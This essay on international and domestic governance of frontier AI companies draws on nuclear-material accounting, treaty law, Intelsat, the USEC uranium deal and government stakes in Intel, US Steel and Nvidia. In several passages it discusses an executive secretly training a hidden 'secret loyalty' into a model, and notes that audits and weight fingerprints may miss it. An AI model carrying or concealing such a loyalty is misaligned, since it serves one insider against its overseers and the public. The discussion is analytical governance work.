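Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised outside evaluation in the White House accord of 29 September. The accord encourages each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so the companies still largely decide what outsiders may examine. A board committee could be useful if evaluators reported to it without going through the chief executive. But at Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to replace the committee's members.

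### The uranium missing at NUMEC

Private insiders have come under suspicion in the nuclear industry too. In the 1960s the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, processed uranium that belonged to the US government. In 1965 more than 200 pounds (about 90 kg) of weapons-grade uranium was missing from its plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

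Inspectors find a shortage like this by comparing how much material a plant should have with how much it does have. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and measures 10 kg in its waste. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 100 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also have stuck to the pipes or gone out with badly measured waste.

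Nobody established what happened to the uranium missing from NUMEC. Some people suspected the company and its officers of sending it to Israel for its secret bomb programme. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, reported that there was no hard evidence of this despite numerous government investigations, and that the uranium might lie in an old nuclear waste dump nearby. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined the company's accounting in *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* (1967), then reviewed the affair again in 1978 without resolving it.

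One claim points more firmly towards theft. In a request for government records, *NUMEC/Apollo Affair NRC*, Best (2016) wrote that the CIA told senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in February 1976 that it believed the uranium had gone to Israel. Because this claim comes from the request rather than the records themselves, it is weak evidence of what the CIA thought, and even weaker evidence of what happened to the uranium.

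The government knew how much uranium it had supplied to NUMEC, so accounting could show that some was unaccounted for without a confession or a whistleblower. It couldn't show who had taken the uranium, or whether anyone had. Investigators of an AI company might not even learn that something was wrong, because an executive could copy a model or use a cluster without permission for an evening and nothing would be missing.

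Records of computing time could expose a large unauthorised training run, because the chips it used would be unavailable for other work. They would be much less useful if the executive added a secret loyalty during a run that the company had already approved. The nearest equivalent to a uranium inventory may be the digital fingerprint that Forethought recommends. The company calculates a short code from a model's weights as soon as training ends and keeps copies of the code in several safe places. If a later calculation gives a different code, someone has changed the weights. But this check can't detect a secret loyalty that was already in the model when the company calculated the first code.

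## Can a treaty bind a private company?

A treaty can bind a private company if the government that signed it passes and enforces the necessary laws. The treaties on outer space and chemical weapons work this way. The satellite organisation Intelsat even gave a private American company a seat and votes. State ownership matters less than the argument about nuclear consortia assumes, because international law doesn't usually treat a state-owned company's acts as the state's own. These arrangements do little if the host government doesn't want to enforce the rules.

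### When a company's act counts as the state's

The standard rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They make a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and police forces, and of other bodies while they exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison. A state is also responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for everyone who lives or does business on its territory.

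Control is hard to prove. In the 1980s Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the contras, rebels it funded and supported. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To make it responsible for their abuses, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which they took place. An international criminal tribunal later accepted a looser test, though in a case about individual guilt. Under the stricter test, a government could pay for an AI company's data centre without being legally responsible for what the chief executive did there.

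The Commission treats a company as separate from its owner even when the owner is a state. In one case, a state-owned oil company in Iran seized property, but the claims tribunal did not treat the seizure as Iran's act because nobody proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the company to do it. In other cases, claimants showed that a state had used its shares to get a particular result, and the tribunal held the state responsible.

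Officials are different. A state answers for them even when they disobey orders, provided they are acting in their official capacity. Applied to an AI system with a secret loyalty, the rules would give these results:

| Who orders the secret loyalty | Does the state answer for the act itself? |
|---|---|
| The head of a government AI agency, acting in office but against instructions | Yes |
| The chief executive of any company, on a minister's instructions | Yes |
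| The chief executive of a state-owned company, on his own initiative | Usually not |
| The chief executive of a private company, on his own initiative | No |

The important legal distinction is therefore between government agencies and companies, whether state-owned or private. Urenco, Eurodif and the Angarsk centre were all companies. If a Urenco manager had secretly misused the centrifuges, the British and Dutch shareholdings alone would not have made the misuse an act of either state.

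A state can still be at fault for doing nothing. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. Lawyers for the League of Nations advised that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the killers. Today the same reasoning applies to a government that lets a mob seize an embassy. It would apply to AI companies too, but "reasonable measures" is vague, and a government could plausibly claim that it could not have known what a company's engineers were doing. A treaty can remove that excuse by listing the measures a government must take.

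### Rockets and chemical plants

States can also agree to take responsibility for more than the general rules require. Under Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, each state is responsible for its national activities in space, whether carried out by a government agency or a private body. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. When an American company launches a satellite, the United States is responsible for it, even if no official helped design it. This gives governments a good reason to license launches.

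A similar article in an AI treaty could make each state responsible for every frontier model that companies train on its territory. That would change the last two rows of the table to "yes". It would not specify how the government should supervise the companies, or give anyone a way to detect a secret loyalty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site prints in full, requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. The government must make such acts a crime, including when its citizens commit them abroad. It must also set up a national authority and report its laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The model law the OPCW has circulated begins "No person shall" and lists developing,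 producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons.

Plants that make certain listed chemicals are also subject to national controls and reporting rules, and must admit OPCW inspectors, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspections apply to both state-owned and private plants.

This is the most useful precedent for dealing with company insiders, because the criminal law applies to individuals. An executive who orders his chemists to make nerve gas can go to prison, however many shareholder votes he holds. An AI treaty could likewise oblige governments to make it a crime for anyone, including a chief executive, to give a model a secret loyalty or order someone else to. Enforcement would be harder, because chemical inspectors have a list of substances and can take samples, whereas auditors have often failed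 to find hidden loyalties even in small models.

A government also can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The International Law Commission traces this rule to the case of the *Wimbledon*, a ship that Germany refused to let through the Kiel Canal. Germany cited its neutrality orders, but the court held that they could not override the peace treaty, which required Germany to let the ship pass. A host state therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that its parliament never passed an AI law. The state would be in breach, but the company would still have no legal duty to change anything.

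### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat came closer to making a private company a party. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. In 1971 they agreed on permanent rules, which replaced the original temporary ones in 1973.

Intelsat had two agreements. Governments signed the first, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), which set out the organisation's purpose and governing bodies. Each government then either signed the second, the Operating Agreement, or chose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it instead. The signatories of the Operating Agreement supplied the capital and received the returns. A company could therefore owe duties directly to Intelsat,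 while its government owed separate duties to the other governments. The first agreement left relations between a government and its chosen company to that country's own law.

The American signatory was Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, which Congress created in 1962. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the dispute over Comsat's ownership. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it feared that legislation for a public one would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The result was a private company under some state influence. Telephone and telegraph companies held half the shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six directors, and the President appointed three more.

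Three directors out of fifteen couldn't carry a vote, but the 1962 statute gave the government a stronger power by letting the President supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies. Federal departments later used a formal process to instruct Comsat on what positions to take at Intelsat. Although the company had private shareholders, it was expected to vote as the government wished on foreign policy.

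Each signatory supplied capital and held board votes roughly in proportion to its share of the traffic on the satellites. Under the 1964 rules this gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The permanent rules capped any one governor at 40% of the votes and divided power among three bodies.

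| Body | Members | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Long-term policy, treaty amendments |
| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or their chosen companies | One each | General rules on access and charges |
| Board of Governors | Large investors and groups of smaller ones | By traffic, up to 40% | Budgets, contracts, running the satellites |

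The board tried to agree unanimously. If it couldn't, a proposal could pass in two ways: with the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. If there were 20 governors and Comsat's had 40% of the votes, the others, with 60%, couldn't reach two-thirds without Comsat. But any 17 of them could still pass the proposal, so Comsat needed three allies to be sure of blocking it.

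Intelsat's board could also dismiss the director general for cause without asking anyone else, a power that the Treaty of Almelo doesn't expressly give Urenco's Joint Committee.

At first, though, Intelsat had no director general. Comsat managed the system, and the 1971 agreement kept Comsat on under contract until 1979. Comsat was also the largest investor, so it held both roles, much as France did at Eurodif. Intelsat's secretary general served as an observer for the other members. Comsat had to give him the information he needed to keep the board informed and let him or his staff sit in on major contract negotiations, but he could not take part in the negotiations or supervise Comsat. The METR researchers at Anthropic similarly have access but no power to give orders. Unlike them, the secretary general reported to a board that could act on what he found.

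Intelsat had little power over rivals. A member that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the Assembly first, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. Domestic satellite systems competed with Intelsat from the 1970s, regional ones from the 1980s and fibre-optic cables from the 1990s. Because Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rates, price cuts on busy routes also applied in poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States had less interest in winning those countries' goodwill.

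In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company. The company took over the satellites, and the signatories exchanged their investment shares for ordinary shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving the public, but governments gave up the board through which their chosen signatories had run the network.

Comsat shows that a company with private shareholders can take on duties within a treaty organisation. But Congress wrote those duties into law before Comsat had any shareholders who could object, and Comsat had no founder with a majority of the votes. An existing AI company would have to agree to such terms, or its government would have to impose them.

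### USEC and the Russian warheads

The United States had a harder time when it relied on a company to carry out an agreement with Russia. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would take 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons, dilute it and sell it as reactor fuel. The uranium was enough for more than 20,000 weapons, and Russia expected about $12 billion for it over twenty years.

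The American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that Congress had created to run the country's enrichment plants, so USEC was buying fuel that competed with its own. The physicist Thomas Neff explained in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that larger Russian deliveries would have cut the output of USEC's two plants and raised the cost of each unit. For example, if a plant has fixed costs of $400 million a year and produces 8 million units, its fixed cost is $50 per unit. If imports replace half its output, that cost doubles to $100 per unit.

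In 1997 USEC accepted fuel from only 13.4 tonnes of weapons uranium, even though the government, which still owned all of the company, had tried to make it keep to the agreement. The conflict between USEC's costs and the government's promise to Russia therefore began before the company had private shareholders.

Congress had already passed a law in 1996 to privatise USEC. The usual argument for privatisation, made at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, was that the government should not run a company whose customers were all private. Dan Schaefer, who chaired a House subcommittee, wanted the sale to raise as much as possible for taxpayers. He also wanted the company to survive on its own, so that the country would keep its enrichment industry and the government wouldn't have to intervene again.

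Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, objected in the New York Times that a privatised USEC seeking profits "would have little incentive" to buy the Russian fuel, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1998).

The government went ahead in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion, according to the GAO. It kept some powers over USEC. An executive order, printed in the U.S. Code (2014), set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee to monitor the company and make sure it carried out the Russian agreement in full. When USEC needed a new licence, the committee could tell the nuclear regulator whether the company was performing acceptably. The government could also appoint another buyer. Neff thought the government had little power beyond that, since USEC now answered mainly to its shareholders.

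In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as the government's buyer unless it got more federal money. It asked for as much as $200 million, didn't get it, and withdrew the threat on 1 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal' Back on Track*. The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* alleged that insider dealing had marred the privatisation and that company officials and advisers had received millions of dollars in benefits. Critics quoted by Government Executive (2001) argued that Schaefer's fear had come true and the government would have to rescue the business.

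The Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* defended the company. It put USEC's own economic production at about 5 million units of enrichment a year and its Russian purchases at 5.5 to 6 million. If those figures are right, the private company was by then getting more than half its supply from the fuel Stiglitz had expected it to avoid.

Russia eventually delivered fuel made from all 500 tonnes, and the programme ended in 2013 (interview, Columbia Climate School, 2026). USEC stopped enriching uranium at its last plant the same year and filed for bankruptcy in 2014, partly because its old plants used so much electricity. Stiglitz was right about the incentive. The government still got its uranium, but not the lasting American enrichment company that Schaefer wanted.

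USEC's threat to resign was weaker than it sounded because the government could have hired another buyer. Replacing a frontier AI company would be harder if only one or two companies could do the work.

### Which laws would an AI treaty need?

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out the domestic powers that would have to come first. Companies would have to notify the government before a very large training run, and might later need its approval. They would also have to meet security standards, report how they used their data centres and submit to audits. Eventually they would need permission to release a high-risk model.

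Belfield also describes a way to check usage reports without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The government could enforce all this by denying new chips to companies that refused to take part.

These powers would do more to prevent a reckless release than to prevent a power grab, which might rely on a model the company never released. To restrain insiders, a treaty would also need rules on internal use, protection for employees who report misconduct, and criminal penalties for the people responsible.

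The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it excludes military and national security uses. An American executive who kept a model for himself in an American data centre would be largely beyond the Commission's reach.

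California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and requires developers to send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using their own models internally. These last two provisions are more relevant to insiders than rules on product launches. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

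Illinois's audit law adds an outside check on what companies say about themselves. How well it protects against a disloyal chief executive depends on whether auditors can examine training data and internal use without relying on him for access. An audit of written safety procedures could find them all in order even if the executive ignored them.

State laws are also a shaky basis for an international promise. American states can't sign treaties, and Congress can override their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

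As of autumn 2026, US federal law doesn't require a company to have a licence to train or run a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report very large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The government does control exports of advanced chips, and ordinary criminal law covers hacking, fraud and violence, so an executive who attacked a military network could go to prison if the attack failed. The United States would need a new statute to give inspectors a right of entry before an attack.

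### When the host government won't enforce the treaty

A country's promise to other countries doesn't always become law at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told about their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that they didn't have to, because Congress had not made the ruling part of domestic law and the President couldn't do so alone. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August, which breached the obligations the United States still had to Mexico.

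An AI treaty could fail in the same way, or a government could pass the law and then understaff the regulator, renew every licence or decline to prosecute. Treaty partners may find it hard to tell from abroad whether a regulator is lenient or is protecting a company it favours. They could complain, go to arbitration if the treaty provides for it, or leave.

They could also withhold chips. Belfield suggests that only countries with an approved system of AI regulation should be allowed to import the most advanced ones. This would put pressure on countries that have to buy them from abroad, but the United States already has most of the world's AI computing capacity and designs most of the leading chips. It depends on other countries for manufacturing, though, and Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. Two of the most important companies are in the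 Netherlands and Taiwan. If those countries cut off supplies, they could delay the next American cluster, but the existing ones would keep running.

If the host government colluded with the company, its treaty partners would have a sound legal claim once they discovered the collusion, but they would rely on that government's regulator to tell them about it. Intelsat's foreign members had votes on the board and an observer alongside the private manager. Under a treaty that only requires each government to regulate its own companies, foreign partners would have neither unless they negotiated for them.

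## What would a government stake in an AI company change?

A government stake that brought only a share of the profits would do nothing to restrain insiders. The government would need to know what was happening inside the company and be able to block decisions or help choose who makes them. The US government's 9.9% holding in the chipmaker Intel carries almost none of these powers, and the American proposals of 2026 for stakes in AI developers were mainly about sharing wealth. Yet President Trump helped put a chief executive back in charge of Nvidia in November 2026, even though the government owned no shares in the company.

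### Five rights that a stake can carry

A shareholder normally gets several rights together, but a company and an investor can agree on almost any combination.

| Right | What the holder gets | Use against a disloyal executive |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Dividends, and any gain from selling the shares | None |
| Votes | A say in electing directors and in major changes such as mergers | Only with enough votes to change the board |
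| Vetoes | The power to block decisions on an agreed list | Strong, if the executive needs one of those decisions |
| Appointments | The choice of one or more directors | A director can question executives and vote to dismiss them |
| Information | Access to records, staff or premises | Can expose a plot but not stop it |

Suppose a chief executive wants to train a secret loyalty into the company's next model. Owning shares wouldn't help the government stop him, because its dividends wouldn't change and shareholders don't vote on training runs. A veto wouldn't stop him directly either, because he wouldn't ask for permission. But he might first need to remove some obstacles by dismissing the head of security, ending an outside evaluator's access or arranging unlogged use of a model without safeguards. If the government had a veto over those steps, he would have to get its consent or break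 the rule, and a colleague might notice if he broke it.

A veto is much more useful to a government that also has information about the company, and a director is well placed to get it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a director can inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, while a shareholder has to justify a request and can see much less. However, a director chosen by the government still owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders, which may limit what he can pass on to officials. He may also depend on executives to tell him what to look for, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023.

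Votes would give a government little influence in a company whose founder holds special shares. In the earlier example, a founder with ten of a company's 100 shares had 53% of the votes because each of his shares carried ten votes. If the company issued enough new one-vote shares for a government to own 5% of the total, the government would have 2.7% of the votes and the founder would still have a majority. If the government owned half of all the shares, it and the founder would each have about 34% of the votes, and both would need allies to win.

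Holders of special rights already choose every director at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares couldn't choose any unless it negotiated its own special right.

### Stakes that governments already hold

The US government agreed in August 2025 to buy its Intel shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal support that it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It is Intel's largest single shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, but its voting promise leaves it less free to oppose management than an ordinary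 small shareholder.

One term does put some pressure on Intel's management. For five years, the government can buy another 5% of the company cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This makes selling the factories more costly for the other shareholders without forbidding it.

The government's stake in Intel did very well as an investment. By May 2026 it was worth more than $50 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the government can realize this gain only by selling shares. Trump thought it could sell them slowly without making the share price plummet.

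The government's stake in US Steel has almost the opposite design. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a golden share that pays nothing. The share lets the President veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad and closing some plants. It also lets him choose one independent director. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that the President would use his veto.

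The threat worked partly because a company can't wind down a steelworks in secret, and US Steel had already told the workers. An executive who added a hidden loyalty to a model wouldn't announce it.

US Steel's charter also gives the veto to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, for as long as he is president, and no other official has to agree. When he leaves office, the veto passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

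China's government has obtained similar rights with very small shareholdings, which it calls special management shares. In 2020 a state-backed firm paid about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) for 1% of an important subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. The firm got one of three seats on the subsidiary's board, as at ByteDance, and a veto over some decisions about content and fundraising. Its director can't outvote the other two but can follow what the board is doing. The Chinese government mainly wanted to control what people read and watch, so these shares are a better example of how a state can gain access to a company's decisions than of how it can protect the public from the company's leaders.

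State funds from the Gulf and Singapore own minority stakes in several frontier developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's GIC was one of two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. None of these stakes is publicly known to have come with a board seat.

American rules discourage foreign investors from taking board seats in sensitive technology businesses. The government committee that reviews foreign deals can examine even a small investment in such a business if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a part in decisions about the technology. A foreign fund that wants only profits faces fewer obstacles. MGX did get a director at TikTok's American business, in which it took a 15% stake in January 2026, but the US government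 had approved that deal.

Even a purely financial investor may have some influence. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that he favoured taking Gulf money on narrow financial terms. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such investors some soft power.

| Holding | Profit | Votes | Vetoes | Appointments | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
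| US government in Intel | 9.9% | Must support the board on most matters | None | None | No special rights |
| US Steel golden share | None | None | Listed decisions | One director | Through the director |
| Chinese state firm in Weibo's subsidiary | 1% | 1% | Some content and funding decisions | One director of three | Through the director |
| Gulf and Singaporean funds in frontier developers | Minority shares | Terms mostly unpublished | None known | None known | Terms mostly unpublished |

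### The American debate in 2026

The idea of a public stake in American AI developers came partly from the industry. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed it with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to help finance an investment fund, and American households would share in the returns. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) compares the idea to Alaska's payments to residents from oil revenue.

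In a New York Times article on 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of each leading AI company. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), the companies would hand over the shares through a one-time tax, and people in the industry were discussing stakes of only 1 to 5%.

Trump responded on 5 June while talking to reporters on his plane. The Office of the Federal Register lists the exchange as *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026). He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies. He also said his economic views and Sanders's were closer than people expected. Neither man said much about how the government would use its votes.

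Fortune (2026) objected that most of these companies were losing money, so a stake in them would amount to a bailout. The objection is weaker for donated shares, which would cost the government nothing upfront, but the households expecting a dividend might wait a long time for one. A fund can pay them only if the companies distribute profits or the fund sells shares.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* calculated that this would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar share to a government-run fund.

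Some of Trump's officials disliked the idea. On 16 September the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, answered "I hope not" when an interviewer asked whether the government should own parts of AI companies. He didn't want officials involved in running them, BOL News reported. But he warned against leaving too much power with a small group of AI executives, and thought agencies could deal with this by enforcing existing law. Enforcing existing law is a weak check on insiders when their conduct is legal or nobody outside the company can see it.

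Trump told TIME (2026) on 28 September that regulation could put AI companies out of business. In the same interview, he ruled out nationalising the companies, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). But when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

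By early December 2026 neither the White House nor any leading developer had announced an agreement. Trump was talking instead about a stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading, then told the New York Post the next day that it was "probably not too late". He had not raised the idea with Nvidia.

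A stake in an AI company would add to the many corporate stakes the US government already holds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired stakes during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but Cato's Tad DeHaven says it did not authorise these stakes. Public figures for the holdings don't always match. For example, CBS News puts the government's share of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries at roughly 2%, while Deutscher reported 1%.

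Congress may soon demand a better account. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and some of them had already asked for documents about stakes in three mining and materials companies because they were concerned that the government might favour these companies when it issued permits. DeHaven expects Democrats to examine the stakes closely in 2027.

### When the owner is also the regulator

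A government with shares in an AI company gains when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. The same government might have to delay that company's next model or prosecute its chief executive.

The amounts at stake depend on the size of the holding. Suppose a regulator delayed an OpenAI model and the company's value fell by 10%, from $852 billion to about $767 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion on paper, while one with 50% would lose $43 billion. The US federal government spends around $7 trillion a year, so the smaller loss would hardly affect its finances.

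The government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits through corporate tax, a much larger share than a 5% holding would bring, so it has a financial reason to want AI companies to prosper. The tax applies to all of them, whereas a stake in one would give officials a reason to favour it over its rivals. DeHaven compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If every leading developer gave up the same 5%, as Altman suggested, the government would have less reason to prefer one of them but more reason to go easy on the whole industry.

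Politicians may care about a stake for the credit it brings them as well as for the revenue. "Do I get credit for it?" Trump asked Fortune magazine about the rise in Intel's shares. A president who has boasted about an investment may be reluctant to approve an investigation that would lower its value.

The reported purpose of OpenAI's offer is also concerning. Financial Express wrote that the plan was meant to ease tensions over regulation, after the administration reportedly delayed some advanced models over cybersecurity worries. If so, OpenAI would be giving shares to its regulator in the hope of easier treatment, and the public would receive a dividend instead of having the company properly supervised.

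Trump had already made a similar deal with Nvidia without taking any shares. In August 2025 he asked for 20% of its revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated him down to 15%, according to Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*. Officials restrict these exports for security reasons, but under such a deal the government earns more when it allows more of them.

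### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

A government stake in an AI company would change who controls the company only if it came with rights over its decisions. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries no comparable equity stake, yet lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar veto at an AI company could let a government block a sale or a change to safety rules. It would restrain insiders only if the government could also find out what they were doing, which might require inspection rights or a board seat. These powers could also give a single government too much influence over the company. Requiring several governments to agree before using them would reduce that risk, but could also delay action against insiders.

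Nvidia's board unanimously accepted Jensen Huang's resignation, and its chair told investors that he would not return. The following weekend, Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. They assured the board that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration wouldn't treat his return as a problem. The directors wanted to know what Trump would say in public, and the two sides went over the wording in advance. The board reinstated Huang on Monday, 23 November.

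In *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*, Haberman, Swan and Barnes of the New York Times similarly reported that Trump asked Vance to work with the board, and that Vance helped it get the assurances it needed. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

Trump may have exaggerated his influence. Nvidia's shares had lost about 30% since the resignation, which gave the directors a strong reason of their own to reconsider. CBS News reported that before the weekend they were privately signalling interest in Huang's return. Nvidia said in a statement printed in CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) that its directors had met Huang and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. Haberman and her colleagues also found it unclear how much pressure Trump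 had needed to exert.

Even so, Trump could assure the board about what prosecutors and security officials thought of Huang, which no ordinary shareholder could do. In August 2025, Intel's board had seen the same kind of power used against its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Trump publicly demanded that Tan resign over his business ties to China, as Fox Business' *Trump administration explores US stake in Intel in push for chip dominance* recounts. The government owned no Intel shares at the time. Later that month Intel agreed to sell it a tenth of the company, and Tan kept his job.

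Huang's return shows how a head of government could help an executive survive a decision by the board, which is the main legal check on executives in most companies. Nobody has accused Huang of planning a power grab. The President's financial disclosures also showed personal holdings in Nvidia worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House said that outside institutions managed them and denied any conflict of interest.

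### Restraining the company or strengthening the President

People who favour a public stake can argue that a President can influence a company even when the government owns no shares. The administration dealt with Nvidia through private calls, which the public learned about mainly from leaks and Trump's own interviews. Formal rights would at least be written down. A contract could limit the government to certain vetoes and a single director, and a court could enforce those limits. Worried employees might also be able to approach the public director, who wouldn't owe his job to the chief executive.

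Formal rights might add to the President's informal power without replacing it. He could still call directors and offer them assurances, and he would also have his own appointee on the board. If he wanted the company's help against political opponents, that director could tell him who was resisting and press for their removal. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, despite pressure from the Pentagon. If the government had held a veto over the company's major decisions, Anthropic might have found it much harder to keep refusing.

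Much therefore depends on who exercises the rights. A fund could hold the shares for the public without any votes, which would limit the President's opportunities but do nothing to restrain insiders. Information rights could go to inspectors who report to Congress as well as the White House, so a president protecting an executive couldn't simply suppress their findings. Vetoes could cover a few safety decisions, such as removing an evaluator, but not the choice of customers and products.

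None of the American proposals went into this much detail. PYMNTS points out that it wasn't clear whether the money would go to the Treasury, where Congress would decide how to spend it, or to a separate fund that politicians would then fight to control. An independent fund would also be hard to protect in the United States, because Trump has dismissed members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent of the President.

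All of these plans also involve only one government, so they would not create joint international ownership. Britain, Japan and other countries would gain no votes, directors or access to records. If the President and a chief executive worked together, one of the people the public needed protection from would control its shares.

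## How do proposals for joint ownership of AI deal with company insiders?

Proposals for joint ownership of AI explain in detail how to stop a government from seizing the project, but say much less about how to stop the people who run it from doing the same. Several would bring in existing AI companies to do the work, so those companies' executives could still direct the training. One proposal forbids AI systems that are loyal to a single person, but provides no inspectors to enforce the rule.

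In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an early plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would have banned the development of advanced AI everywhere in the world except at MAGIC. The three mainly wanted to prevent AI from escaping human control. They did not address whether a ban was politically feasible or what laws it would need. Later plans are more specific about money and votes.

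### An Intelsat for AI

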